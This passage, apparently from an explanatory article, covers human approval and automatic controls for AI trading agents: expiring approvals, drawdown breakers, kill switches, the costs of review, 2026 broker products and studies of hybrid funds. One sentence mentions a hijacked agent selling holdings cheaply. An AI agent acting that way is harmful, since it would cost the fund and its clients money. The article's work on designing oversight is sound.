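The reviewer then needs enough information to decide. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* suggests that customers ask their AI to show the account, side (buy or sell), quantity, order type, limit price, estimated value and available cash before it creates an instruction. This list is good for catching slips, but it describes only the order, so a reviewer of the oil trade could check every item without learning about the licence. The message should also include the rule that held the order and recent news about the company.

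An approval step also needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't answer. At level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale the order lapses, and at level 6 it goes ahead. Lapsing is usually better for a new purchase, because the fund misses a trade but keeps its cash.

### Approvals that expire

Suppose the software proposes buying 40,000 shares at $50 at 10:00, and the portfolio manager approves the order at 10:40, when the price is $53. The purchase now costs $2.12 million instead of the proposed $2 million, and the expected gain may be gone.

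An approval should cover one specific order, with a worst acceptable price, and lapse after a set time. When the manager approves the order, the program fetches a new price. If the price has moved by more than, say, 0.5 percent, the program shows the manager the new figures and asks for approval again. It should also repeat the other checks, because two orders for the same stock that are awaiting approval can each fit within the position limit but together exceed it. Each approval should work only once, so that a network fault that resends the message doesn't repeat the purchase.

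Some crypto firms quote prices that expire. Kraken, a crypto exchange, offers a quote that fixes the price for a short period, and the customer's software has to execute it within that period. Bitpanda's *REST API* also separates creating a quote from accepting it. A firm that guarantees a price bears the risk that the market moves in the meantime, so it can't leave the offer open for long. An ordinary share order carries no such guarantee, so the trading system has to rely on the price check instead.

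An approval can last longer when the signal goes stale slowly. Once an approval expires, the software should start again from current data. The American broker Public handles a shortage of cash similarly. According to Public's *Agents*, an agent without enough buying power skips that run, notifies the customer and tries again when the conditions are next met.

### Orders that reduce risk

People tend to write limits to prevent large bad purchases, and may discover later that the same limits make it hard to sell. Suppose the fund built a $3 million holding in one company through three orders, and the firm then cut its order limit to $500,000 after a bad week. If the police arrest the company's chief executive and the software proposes to sell everything, the limit blocks the order. A trader can sell in six pieces, but each may have to wait for approval while the price falls.

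The usual remedy is to exempt orders that only shrink a position. Let $x$ be the number of shares the fund holds (negative if it has sold short) and $q$ the size of the order (positive for a purchase, negative for a sale). The order shrinks the position if

$$xq < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad |q| \le |x|$$

If the fund holds 60,000 shares, a sale of 40,000 qualifies, but a sale of 80,000 doesn't because it would leave the fund 20,000 shares short. The program has to subtract open sell orders from the number of shares held, $x$, before it checks a new sale. Otherwise, two sales of 40,000 would both pass.

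Orders that shrink a position can skip the value limit and the wait for approval, but they should still face the price check. Dumping $3 million of a thinly traded stock can push its price down sharply, and someone who has hijacked an agent could do real damage by selling everything cheaply. The test for these orders is also applied to one stock at a time. If a fund owns shares in one oil company and is short another, shrinking either position can increase its risk, because the two offset each other. A firm that trades pairs should apply the test to the risk of the whole portfolio.

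Bitpanda's limits could prevent a careless customer's agent from selling a holding quickly. In the broker's example, the agent may buy up to €100 and sell up to €100 a day. An agent that spends 20 days building a €2,000 holding would then need another 20 days to sell it, if the price hasn't changed. The customer can create a new key with different limits, though it would be easier to give the first key a higher limit for sales.

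### The drawdown breaker

A drawdown breaker reduces the software's authority as losses grow. Drawdown is the fall from the account's highest value so far:

$$DD_t = 1 - \frac{V_t}{\max_{s \le t} V_s}$$

Here $V_t$ is the account's value at time $t$. If the fund grows from $100 million to $120 million and then drops to $111 million, its drawdown is 7.5 percent, even though it is still worth more than at the start. The calculation has to leave out deposits and withdrawals, since a client's $10 million withdrawal isn't a trading loss.

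The breaker can work in steps. At a drawdown of 5 percent, it might halve the maximum order size and send every new position to a person for approval. At 10 percent, it might let the software only reduce positions. This is cruder than diagnosing what went wrong, but its main advantage is that it works before anyone has a diagnosis.

A breaker that halts a strategy after losses will trip whether the strategy is broken or just having an ordinary bad month. This is a problem for statistical arbitrage, where a fund bets that the gap between two prices will close. As the gap widens, the fund loses money while its model rates the trade more highly. The breaker makes the fund miss one of its best trades if the gap later closes, but it also keeps the fund from buying more of a stock that has fallen for a lasting reason, such as the company losing its licence. The firm can test the breaker on the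 strategy's past returns to estimate how often it would have tripped unnecessarily.

A person should decide when to restore the software's authority, because an account that may only reduce its positions will eventually hold mostly cash and may never return to its old peak. That person could also reset the peak to the account's current value, which sets the measured drawdown to zero without recovering any losses. If a firm does this after every bad month, the breaker no longer limits its total losses.

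### The kill switch

A kill switch should block new orders before it cancels the open ones, or the faulty software may simply replace the cancelled orders. It should then cancel the parent orders at the broker, because an execution algorithm will send more child orders if only the existing ones are cancelled. Some orders will trade before the cancellation arrives, so the firm has to wait for the broker's confirmations and check its own record of its holdings against the broker's.

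After a stop switch blocks the trading software, the fund still owns what it bought. B2BROKER's *Full-access safety*, a guide from a company that supplies trading technology, warns customers that nobody can undo a filled order. Selling everything automatically is a separate function, and it is risky when there are few buyers. The switch may also have stopped a pair trade halfway, for example after the fund bought shares in one oil company but before it sold another's short. A person therefore needs a way to place closing orders while the software remains blocked.

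A switch that stops one strategy is easier to use than one that stops the whole firm, because a risk manager who isn't sure what is happening will hesitate to halt everything. The switch also needs its own connection to the broker. If it runs on the same server as the strategy, one fault can disable both. A private investor who disables an agent at Robinhood should still check for open orders afterwards, because cutting off an agent's access and cancelling its orders are separate operations.

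### When a review is worth its cost

Sending an order to a person costs money even when the person does the job well. Whether it is worth it depends on seven quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that the order is wrong, and $L$ is the loss if it is.
- $d$ is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong order.
- $f$ is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good order, and $G$ is the gain that the fund then misses.
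- $c$ is the cost of the reviewer's time, and $D$ is the expected cost of the delay.

Without review, the order brings an expected $(1-p)G - pL$. With review, the fund keeps only a share $1-f$ of the gains and suffers only a share $1-d$ of the losses, and it also pays $c$ and $D$. The expected result is then $(1-p)(1-f)G - p(1-d)L - c - D$. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that review pays when

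$$p\,d\,L > (1-p)\,f\,G + c + D$$

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of rejecting good trades, plus time and delay. Solving for $p$ gives the break-even point:

$$p^* = \frac{fG + c + D}{dL + fG}$$

In an illustrative case of the $2 million purchase, a wrong order loses $200,000 and a good one earns $500. The reviewer catches 60 percent of wrong orders and rejects 5 percent of good ones, the reviewer's time costs $20, and the delay costs $300. Then $p^*$ is 345 divided by 120,025, or about 0.29 percent, so review saves money on average if more than about one order in 350 is wrong.

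Delay accounts for most of that cost. If the signal kept its value, so that $D$ were zero, review would pay for itself if about one order in 2,700 were wrong. If the delay cost $3,000, about one in 40 would have to be wrong. The time a person takes to review an order therefore matters far more than their salary, which is a good reason to review slow trades and leave fast ones to hard limits.

For a smaller purchase of $20,000, $L$, $G$ and $D$ might all be a hundredth as large, but reading the order takes just as long. The break-even point rises to about 1.9 percent, mostly because the cost of reading the order stays at $20.

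The controls also affect one another, because $L$ is the loss that remains after every other control has acted. If a tight position limit and a quick breaker limit the worst-case loss to $50,000, the break-even point for the $2 million order rises to about 1.1 percent. Better automatic limits therefore reduce the number of trades that people need to review.

Whether human review gains or loses money can depend on which orders are reviewed. If one order in a thousand is wrong, reviewing every order would lose the fund about $225 per order. If a rule can pick out a group in which 2 percent are wrong, reviewing that group would gain about $2,055 per order. Both figures assume that the reviewer catches 60 percent of wrong orders however many orders arrive, which is probably too generous.

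### Why more exceptions can catch fewer errors

The model in the previous section had reviewers who relaxed because the software was usually right. Even a reviewer who never relaxes has a limited amount of time. Suppose one person has two hours a day for exceptions and divides them equally, and that with $t$ minutes for each, the chance of catching a wrong order is

$$d(t) = 0.6\,(1 - e^{-t/3})$$

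A long look raises the chance to close to 60 percent, while a glance barely raises it. Suppose also that the software proposes 1,000 orders a day, that one of them is wrong on average, and that the rule for exceptions selects the most suspicious orders first. Widening the rule then includes more of the wrong orders, but each added order is less likely to be wrong than the ones before it. The figures in the table are again illustrative.

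| Exceptions a day | Minutes for each | Chance of catching a wrong order | Wrong orders sent for review in 100 days | Wrong orders caught in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 59% | 40 | 24 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | 80 | 30 |
| 120 | 1 | 17% | 95 | 16 |
| 480 | ¼ | 5% | 100 | 5 |

Going from 40 exceptions to 120 sends the reviewer 15 more wrong orders but nearly halves the number caught. A second reviewer would bring that number back only to 28. Review is also no longer worthwhile at 120 exceptions, because only about 0.8 percent of them are wrong and the break-even point, with $d$ at 17 percent, has risen to about 1 percent. A firm that adds another trigger after every incident could easily end up reviewing more orders while catching fewer of the wrong ones.

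Delays also grow as exceptions become more frequent. In the simplest queueing model, where exceptions arrive at random and each takes a reviewer three minutes on average, an order takes an average of 12 minutes to clear review, including the wait, if a new one arrives every four minutes. If one arrives every three and a half minutes, it takes 21. Exceptions also tend to come in bursts, because a turbulent market pushes many orders over their thresholds at once, so an average day is a poor guide to how many reviewers a firm needs.

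### What brokers sold to private investors in 2026

Brokers have had to make the same design choices for customers who have no risk department. In August, PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* sorted the American firms into three groups. Robinhood isolated the agent in a separate account, Interactive Brokers limited AI to giving advice, and Public built its own agent. This division lasted until the end of September, when Robinhood began offering all its customers ready-made agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Roberts (2026) in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*.

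These agents come with more human control than the outside agents that Robinhood customers could connect from May. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* promises a review of each trade before the agent places it, with approvals on by default, though customers can switch them off. Roberts, however, describes the confirmation as something that users opt for. Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. With outside agents, approval depends more on what the customer has told the agent. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. An outside agent can trade only in the separate account, but it can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

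Customers may not keep the default approvals on for long. Robinhood also advertises "Loops", in which an agent checks the market every morning or runs a strategy overnight. If approvals stay on, an order proposed at 3 a.m. has to wait until the customer wakes up, so the customers who most want Loops have a strong reason to turn approvals off.

Scalable Capital, a German broker and bank, connected customers' accounts to outside AI assistants in August. According to *Agentic Investing*, customers approve orders in the company's own app before execution, and can give the assistant read-only, restricted or full access. The assistant never handles payments, and customers can deposit and withdraw money only through the company's website and app. Requiring approval in a separate app is a good choice because an assistant that misunderstands its instructions can't also misreport the customer's answer.

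At Interactive Brokers, the AI drafts an instruction, and the customer reviews and submits it in a tab on the broker's platform. Chmiel (2026), in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*, reported in June that every order needed manual approval. Interactive Brokers nevertheless lists sample prompts under the heading "Autonomous Trading", including one to close any stock position that falls 15 percent below its purchase cost. If the customer still has to approve that sale, it will wait until the customer sees it, and the position may fall much further in the meantime.

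Bitpanda's arrangement is harder to classify. According to its help page, the assistant executes trades only when the customer confirms them. But Bitpanda (2026) says in a blog post that customers can authorise an individual order or consent in advance to later ones. Advance consent makes the trading fully automated, subject to a daily limit that Bitpanda recommends but does not require.

The AI chat built into B2BROKER's trading terminal asks the customer to confirm each trade, whereas an outside agent with full access can place, cancel and close orders without confirmation. eToro also lets customers connect their own agents, according to Roberts.

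| Product | Does a person approve each order? | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood's own agents | Yes by default; the customer can switch this off | Separate account; limit on how much the agent trades at a time |
| Outside agents at Robinhood | Not if the customer tells the agent to act alone | Separate account |
| Scalable Capital | Yes, in Scalable's app | Three levels of access; no payments by agents |
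| Interactive Brokers | Yes, according to Chmiel in June | The customer submits the order |
| Public | No; the customer approves the agent's plan | Check of buying power before each order |
| Bitpanda | For each order, or once in advance | Optional daily limits on purchases and sales |
| Outside agents at B2BROKER with full access | No | Consent screen before connection |

Few people use these products so far, at least at Robinhood. Roberts reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by late September, before the ready-made agents arrived. On the company's earnings call a month later, chief executive Vlad Tenev said these accounts held more than $250 million (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese). That would be roughly $1,700 per account if the number of accounts hadn't grown since September, and less if it had. Robinhood had 28.9 million funded customers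 and $383 billion in assets at the end of October (Robinhood, 2026), so agents had access to less than 0.1% of the money.

Activity is harder to measure. Roberts also cites nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, which would be about 200 for each of the 150,000 accounts. Most are probably requests for prices and balances, since an agent may look up a stock many times before it buys anything.

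Other brokers expect faster growth. Neil McDonald, the American chief executive of the trading platform Moomoo, told the Wall Street Journal that agents could execute about 20 percent of its trading volume by the end of the year. His company sells the product, and volume can grow without customers earning more. Scalable Capital has been more cautious. According to The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants*, the company admits it doesn't yet know whether the feature improves returns.

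## How to compare the arrangements fairly

A broker such as Scalable Capital could run an experiment to find out whether approving orders helps its customers. It could take 10,000 customers who want the same agent, choose half of them at random to approve every order, and let the agent trade within fixed limits for the rest. Random choice matters because customers who like approving orders may differ from the others in ways that affect their returns. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day contest in which users funded 3,505 agents that traded crypto tokens. Owners who gave concrete, numerical instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as the typical owner. The instructions may have helped, but the owners who wrote them may also just have known more about trading.

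### Changing only the decision rights

An investment firm with a single fund can't split customers into groups, but it can run one strategy in two accounts and give a person a veto in only one. The accounts need the same starting cash, data, fees, limits and trading days. The Exeter students whose work CFA Institute published did the equivalent in simulation by running their execution model and a fixed schedule on identical price paths, so neither could gain from luckier prices.

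Replaying past markets is cheaper than live trading, but, as Sury's students found, a model may have learned the outcomes in training. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. Human reviewers have the same problem, since anyone who worked in finance in March 2020 remembers the rebound.

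A replay can also use news before it was published. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock after a good earnings headline and sells it short after a bad one. The rule earned 32 basis points per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date and traded at closing prices. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the test traded on them before they were public. When the test used each headline's actual release time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

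It is harder to keep the risk equal. A reviewer who vetoes a third of all purchases leaves the account with more cash, so it will lose less in a falling market even if the vetoes are random. In Wang's replay of 2022, a fund that tracks the American stock market lost 18.6 percent, and all six language models lost less on average. They had only 44 percent of their money in stocks on an average day. The usual correction is a regression of the account's returns on the market's:

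$$r_t = \alpha + \beta m_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_t$ and $m_t$ are the returns of the account and the market, minus the return on cash. $\beta$ measures how strongly the account moves with the market, $\alpha$ is the average return that this exposure doesn't explain, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Wang also corrects for the account's exposure to small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. If a veto lowers $\beta$ and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, the firm could have got the same result more cheaply by holding more cash.

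Another check compares the reviewer with chance. If a reviewer vetoed 30 purchases in a year, a program can veto 30 others at random from the same days and industries. It can repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the random vetoes did worse than the reviewer's. Wang used this method to test the choice of stocks. The agents' decisions beat 54 percent of random choices on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from decisions made without skill.

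### Returns, rare losses and errors

Suppose human review costs a fund $25,000 a year, net of its everyday benefits, and prevents a $2 million loss that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance of happening each year. The review is worth having because it prevents an expected loss of $100,000 a year. But in about three out of four five-year periods, the loss would not have happened even without review, so the account without review earns more. A firm therefore needs to report the average return and the size of rare losses separately.

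A fair comparison should also count errors directly, including the ones people cause. A reviewer may pass a bad order, reject a good one, or mistype a change to the quantity. The firm can measure how often reviewers stop or pass bad orders by planting some in the queue, with a hard block behind the reviewer in case one gets through. Wang tested software this way, by planting 48 leaks of future information in the replay. An automatic check caught all 48 when it examined the days on which the agent traded, but it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when it examined fixed days instead.

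### Keeping a shadow record

Few firms will run a second account just to measure the value of human review. A cheaper method is to keep a shadow record, a log of what the software would have done without human intervention. Suppose the software proposes 100 trades in a month and the portfolio manager vetoes three. The firm follows the prices of those three stocks, applies the software's own rule for selling, and finds that the trades would have made $4,000, lost $15,000 and made $2,000. The vetoes therefore saved $9,000, before the costs of review and delay.

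Two of the three vetoes were mistakes in hindsight, which is why the share of correct vetoes is a poor measure of a reviewer. The $9,000 leaves out the 97 trades that the manager approved, whose prices may have risen while they waited for review. In this example, the delay costs an average of $60 per approved trade, and reading each order costs $20.

| Item | Effect on the fund |
|---|---|
| Three vetoes | +$9,000 |
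| Delay on 97 approved trades | −$5,820 |
| Reading 100 orders | −$2,000 |
| Total | +$1,180 |

If the delay cost $73 a trade instead of $60, the review would lose money. To measure the cost of delay, the firm has to log the price when the software proposed each trade and the price the firm paid. It should also count delays that saved money, because prices sometimes fall while a buy order waits.

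Delay affects returns much more in some markets than in others. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, recalculated the returns of 21 language models as if each had held the portfolio it chose some days earlier. A two-day delay improved returns on American stocks by about 0.03 percent. On Polymarket, where people bet on events such as an interest rate rise, delays reduced returns by about 2 percent. Yu and colleagues conclude that delay systematically hurts performance, but the result for stocks only weakly supports that.

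Luck affects trades so much that a single trade is little evidence of the effect of delay. Barton and colleagues ran identical set-ups on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one set-up lost $88 and the other made $21.

A shadow record is less reliable when orders move prices. If the software had bought $2 million of shares, its buying would have raised the price and added about $1,800 to the cost of the purchase, based on the average that Beason and Wahal found for larger orders. The firm can subtract an estimate like this from the recorded profit on each vetoed trade. For a bond that trades twice a week, nobody knows what the fund would have paid, and a vetoed purchase that looks profitable in the record may have been impossible at the recorded price.

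The real and shadow accounts also diverge over time. After a veto, the software may spend the unused cash on another stock, which changes its later proposals. A firm can limit this problem by scoring each override over a fixed period, such as 20 trading days, and by running a complete shadow portfolio.

Barton and colleagues used a similar method to test when to sell. They took 6,400 closed positions from a later group of crypto agents and calculated what each would have earned if a fixed rule had closed it after a 2 percent fall or a 4 percent rise. The purchases were the same, so only the exits differed. The fixed rule beat the agents by 39 basis points per position, although the positions still lost money on average. Most of the trades were simulated and left out the cost of moving the price, so the gain could be smaller in a real market. A firm could compare a trader's exits with a rule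 in the same way.

### How much evidence is enough

Statisticians usually judge a difference by its t-statistic, the average difference divided by its standard error. If there is no real difference, values above 2 or below −2 occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. For annual returns, the calculation needs only the information ratio, $IR$, which is the average yearly return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that yearly difference. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, $T$, so

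$$t \approx IR \times \sqrt{T}$$

An information ratio of 0.5 is good for a professional manager, but a fund with that true ratio needs about 16 years of returns for its expected t-statistic to reach 2. After 16 years, it still has only an even chance of scoring above 2. It needs about 32 years for an 80 percent chance.

Comparing two versions of one strategy takes much less time than comparing two different funds. If each account has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their returns have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the difference is

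$$\sigma_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 percent a year and a human veto adds 1 percentage point to annual return. Two different funds whose returns have a correlation of 0.5 have a $\sigma_d$ of 10 percent, so the information ratio is 0.1 and the test takes 400 years. Two accounts that run the same strategy, one of them with a veto, might have a correlation of 0.98. Then $\sigma_d$ is 2 percent, the ratio is 0.5, and the test takes 16 years. Fund databases also have selection problems that more years of data would not fix.

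Looking at individual overrides is faster still, at least for a firm that makes many of them. If overrides gain 10 basis points on average with a standard deviation of 200, the number needed for an expected t-statistic of 2 is

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 200}{10}\right)^2 = 1{,}600$$

A trader who makes one override per trading day would need more than six years to make 1,600. The overrides also have to be independent, and ten vetoes during the same market fall are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Barton and colleagues found that their margins of error were about 2.5 times too narrow when they treated positions opened on the same day as independent. The number of overrides needed grows with the square of this correction, so a correction of the same size would raise it from 1,600 to 10,000.

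A firm should decide before the test starts how long it will run and what counts as an override. Firms will be tempted to check the results every month and stop when they look good, but early results can mislead. When Barton and colleagues repeated one of their tests, the p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect) went from 0.0067 to 0.19 to 0.0277, so someone who stopped at the first figure would have been far too confident.

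### Disasters are too rare to average

If a trading system has a 1 percent chance of a ruinous error each year, it has an 82 percent chance of running for 20 years without one. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a clean record of 20 years is also compatible with an annual risk as high as 14 percent. A firm therefore can't tell from returns alone whether a kill switch or a second approver has made it safer. It has to study the failures that occur, including small ones, and stage others.

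An incident review reconstructs a failure minute by minute to establish what the software proposed, which checks ran, what the people on duty could see, and how much the fund had lost by the time each of them could first have acted. Near misses are just as useful to review, because a fault that costs nothing one day may cause a large loss the next. Barton and colleagues found that in one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their intended protective exit orders. If prices had risen during those two days, the error would not have shown up in the returns.

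Reviewing many incidents can also show where losses are concentrated. The exchange's rules forced 205 of the 6,400 positions to close because losses had used up too much of the collateral. Those 205 positions accounted for 74 percent of gross losses. Most of them belonged to agents that chased rising or falling prices and whose owners had set trading frequency to the maximum, although such agents held only about 11 percent of all positions. Someone who controlled the agents' settings could block that combination.

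A firm can stress-test its system before an incident occurs by feeding it a false price, sending the same order 1,000 times in a test environment, or making the main reviewer unavailable during a staged crash. It then measures how long people take to notice and how much the account loses before trading stops. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated crypto markets with four increasing levels of price manipulation and scores them on returns and drawdown. The same scenarios would also work for comparing teams with and without a veto. But stress tests cover only failures somebody has thought of, and people who know it's a drill may be unusually alert.

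### What benchmarks of trading agents measure

Researchers have built several public benchmarks for trading agents, mostly to compare language models with one another. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave each model $100,000 to trade 20 large American stocks in a replay of four months of 2025. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) and the benchmark by Yu and colleagues used live prices instead. The benchmark in *When Agents Trade*, Agent Market Arena, tests several agent designs with each of five models.

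| Benchmark | Trading period | Result | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | March–June 2025 | 8 of 13 models beat the 0.4% return from buying and holding all 20 stocks | None |
| AI-Trader | October–November 2025 | 3 of 6 models beat the market index in American stocks, none in Chinese stocks, 1 in crypto | Excluded by design |
| LiveTradeBench | August–October 2025 | All 21 models made money in American stocks; 4 did on Polymarket | None |
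| Agent Market Arena | August–September 2025 | The best agent made 40.8% on Tesla shares, against 46.9% from holding them | Experts check samples of the news summaries, not the trades |

These results provide little evidence about who should decide a trade, because no version of the agents had a person who could veto one. They are not strong evidence about the models either. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggle to beat buying and holding, but eight of the 13 they tested did. The best made 2.5 percent, and the benchmark leaves out trading costs. Testing on a single asset would have been badly misleading in Agent Market Arena, where one design lost 29 percent on Tesla and gained 40 percent on the cryptocurrency Ether, whichever model it used.

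Wang's benchmark has more recent results, which account for trading costs. From January 2 to November 11, 2026, the six models had average returns between −0.6 and 8.1 percent, while the American market returned 12.1 percent and a simple trend-following rule returned 19 percent. None of the 91 runs across three market periods had a statistically significant $\alpha$. That is partly because a year of daily returns gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an agent would need an $\alpha$ of roughly 14 percent a year to reach significance. The average $\alpha$ over all runs was −2.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1, which is better evidence that the agents added nothing.

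Luck also makes it hard to rank the models. When Wang ran a model twice, changing only the random seed, the returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was only 8.7 points. A live contest can't rerun the same days to reduce this noise.

The agents also sold stocks as the market fell and were slow to buy them back, a mistake that believers in full automation tend to associate with people. In the replay of 2020, they had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14 percent at its low point, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Wang's models were small or mid-sized, and stronger ones may behave differently. But Barton and colleagues tested three leading models on 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions.

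Other results from 2026 are mixed. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that Alibaba's Qwen made the largest profit in live currency trading. In *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark for options trading, typical returns were negative in every task. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, describe an account with simulated money that gained 34.5 percent between March and August, against 14.4 percent for the American market. By "hybrid" they mean a combination of language models and fixed rules. The account ran on fallback rules during those months, so its return isn't evidence for the language models or for human oversight.

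Public benchmarks may also miss the best agents. Bloomberg (2026) quotes a blog post by Izydorczyk, who expects that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading on them is more profitable than publicizing them.

Barton and colleagues compared their agents with ordinary human traders who had similar account sizes on the same exchange. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made money on 41 percent of their completed trades, while the human traders made money on 50 percent. But the two groups followed different strategies, and the agents took four to five times as much leverage, so the gap may have nothing to do with who made the decisions.

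*AllPath* (2026) offers a comparison closer to a hybrid. It follows a personal trading agent that can revise its own rules. In one period a person had to approve the revisions, and in another the same agent's revisions only had to pass automatic checks. This tests the effect of letting the agent change its rules without human approval. But the market also differed between the two periods, so a difference in returns would have been hard to interpret.

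### Experiments with people who use language models

People who trade with a language model's help are still human traders by the definitions used here. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports on a study, co-written by Xiumin Martin of Washington University in St. Louis, in which private investors traded more like large institutions around company earnings calls after ChatGPT came out. The study is observational, so other changes since 2022 may explain part of the shift.

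Experiments can isolate the effect of the model's help, but some do not include trading. In *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, LeCompte summarises an experiment in which people forecast companies' earnings from either a raw transcript of an earnings call or an AI summary suited to their level of knowledge. The summaries improved accuracy by 18 percent for sophisticated participants and by 7 percent for the others. A better forecast may not lead to a better trade, since the market price may already reflect it.

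*Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026) comes closer to real trading. Eighty volunteers traded simulated money at live prices for three months on a platform with a built-in chatbot. The researchers used the records to test how well language models can imitate individual investors. They could use the same platform to test the chatbot's value by giving it to a random half of the volunteers.

A registered trial, *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, avoids the long wait for evidence from returns. It studies the tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen, known as the disposition effect. Participants trade six artificial assets over 14 rounds. In each round, each asset rises by 6 percent or falls by 5 percent. Each asset has a fixed chance of rising, between 40 and 60 percent, but participants don't know which assets have the better odds.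 The researchers randomly assign participants to three groups to test whether ChatGPT helps them avoid the effect.

An asset with a 60 percent chance of rising gains 1.6 percent a round on average, while one with a 40 percent chance loses 0.6 percent. Since the odds never change, an asset that keeps rising probably has the higher chance, and selling it is usually a mistake. The researchers can judge each decision by these odds instead of by how the price moved. They could add a group in which software trades and a person may veto, and see whether the person vetoed trades in the wrong assets. Real stocks don't have fixed odds, so a person who vetoed well in this game could still do badly in a market where the odds suddenly change.

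The behaviour of the market may also depend on how many traders use AI. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) created experimental markets made up entirely of AI agents and found that the agents, like human traders, show the disposition effect and expect recent price trends to continue. It is not yet known how these patterns carry over to markets that mix people and AI. A trial that gives one small account a veto can measure what the veto is worth to that account, but not how prices would change if most funds adopted the same arrangement.

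## Do funds that mix people and software earn more?

To find out whether hybrid funds earn more, researchers would need to know whether people or software control each decision at hundreds of funds. The databases they use don't record this, so researchers sort funds by the words in their descriptions, the boxes their managers tick or the stocks they own. A fund where a model picks the stocks, an execution algorithm buys them and a manager rules on the exceptions could therefore be classified differently in each study.

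Most of the studies cover hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy people that can borrow money and sell short.

### Systematic and discretionary hedge funds

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared discretionary funds, where people make the daily investment decisions, with systematic funds, where a computer applies rules with little or no daily intervention. It used returns from June 1996 to December 2014, drawn from a database of more than 9,000 funds. It compared macro funds, which bet on things like interest rates, currencies and whole markets, separately from funds that trade shares.

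The table gives yearly averages after fees. Alpha is the return left over after a regression on eight common sources of risk, and the last column divides alpha by the volatility of the returns that the regression doesn't explain.

| Type of fund | Return above cash | Alpha | Alpha per unit of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 0.31 |
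| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 0.25 |

Among equity funds, the discretionary ones earned more before the adjustment, mostly because they were more exposed to a rising stock market. Their alphas were effectively equal, with a difference of only 0.11 percentage points and a t-statistic of −0.11. Systematic macro funds had an alpha 3.28 points higher than discretionary ones, but they were also twice as volatile, and the t-statistic for the difference in alpha was only 1.66.

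Much of that 3.28-point gap depends on how the regression adjusts for one kind of risk. Harvey and colleagues included as a factor the return on a pair of options that pays off when American stocks move sharply in either direction. Buying these options lost money over the period, as buying insurance usually does. Systematic macro funds performed as if they held a lot of these options, so the regression adds 3.21 points to their alpha to offset the losses. It adds 1.28 points for discretionary macro funds, and the difference accounts for 1.9 points of the gap. Harvey and colleagues also counted profits from following price trends across markets as alpha, because that strategy was not well known in 1996. They acknowledge that a study starting today would probably treat it as a standard factor.

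All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, whose AHL division runs systematic funds. They conclude that investors' aversion to such funds may be unjustified, which suits the firm's commercial interests. But they claim only that systematic funds did about as well as discretionary ones, and they warn against taking the results as proof that systematic funds are better.

The study has no group for hybrids. It classifies a fund as systematic if its description contains "algorithm", "approx", "computer", "model", "statistical" or "system", even as part of a longer word, and as discretionary otherwise. A manager who builds a model of each company's profits but trades on instinct could therefore count as systematic. Some hybrids' returns were probably also counted as discretionary. Harvey and colleagues sampled macro funds that were listed as systematic in the database but classified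 as discretionary by their word list, and judged that these were probably partly systematic.

The result may depend on how funds are labelled as systematic or discretionary. Chuang and Kuan (2025), in *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a language model on descriptions of macro funds that the same database had already classified, then used it to sort equity funds. Of the 260 funds in the database's "Quantitative Directional" category, the model classed 89 as discretionary. From 1994 to 2015, systematic funds had higher alphas on average, even among equity funds, where Harvey and colleagues had found a tie. The two teams also chose different risk factors and treated small funds differently, so the labels may not be the only reason their results differ. The model's labels matched the database's for 93 percent of the macro funds held back for testing, but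 the database's labels may be wrong about whether people or software make the decisions.

The results also depend on the years studied. According to CFA Institute, a study by Simona Abis of American mutual funds between 2000 and 2017 found that quantitative funds did better than discretionary ones outside recessions and worse during them. An average for the whole period would partly depend on how many recessions it included.

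### Funds that combine the two

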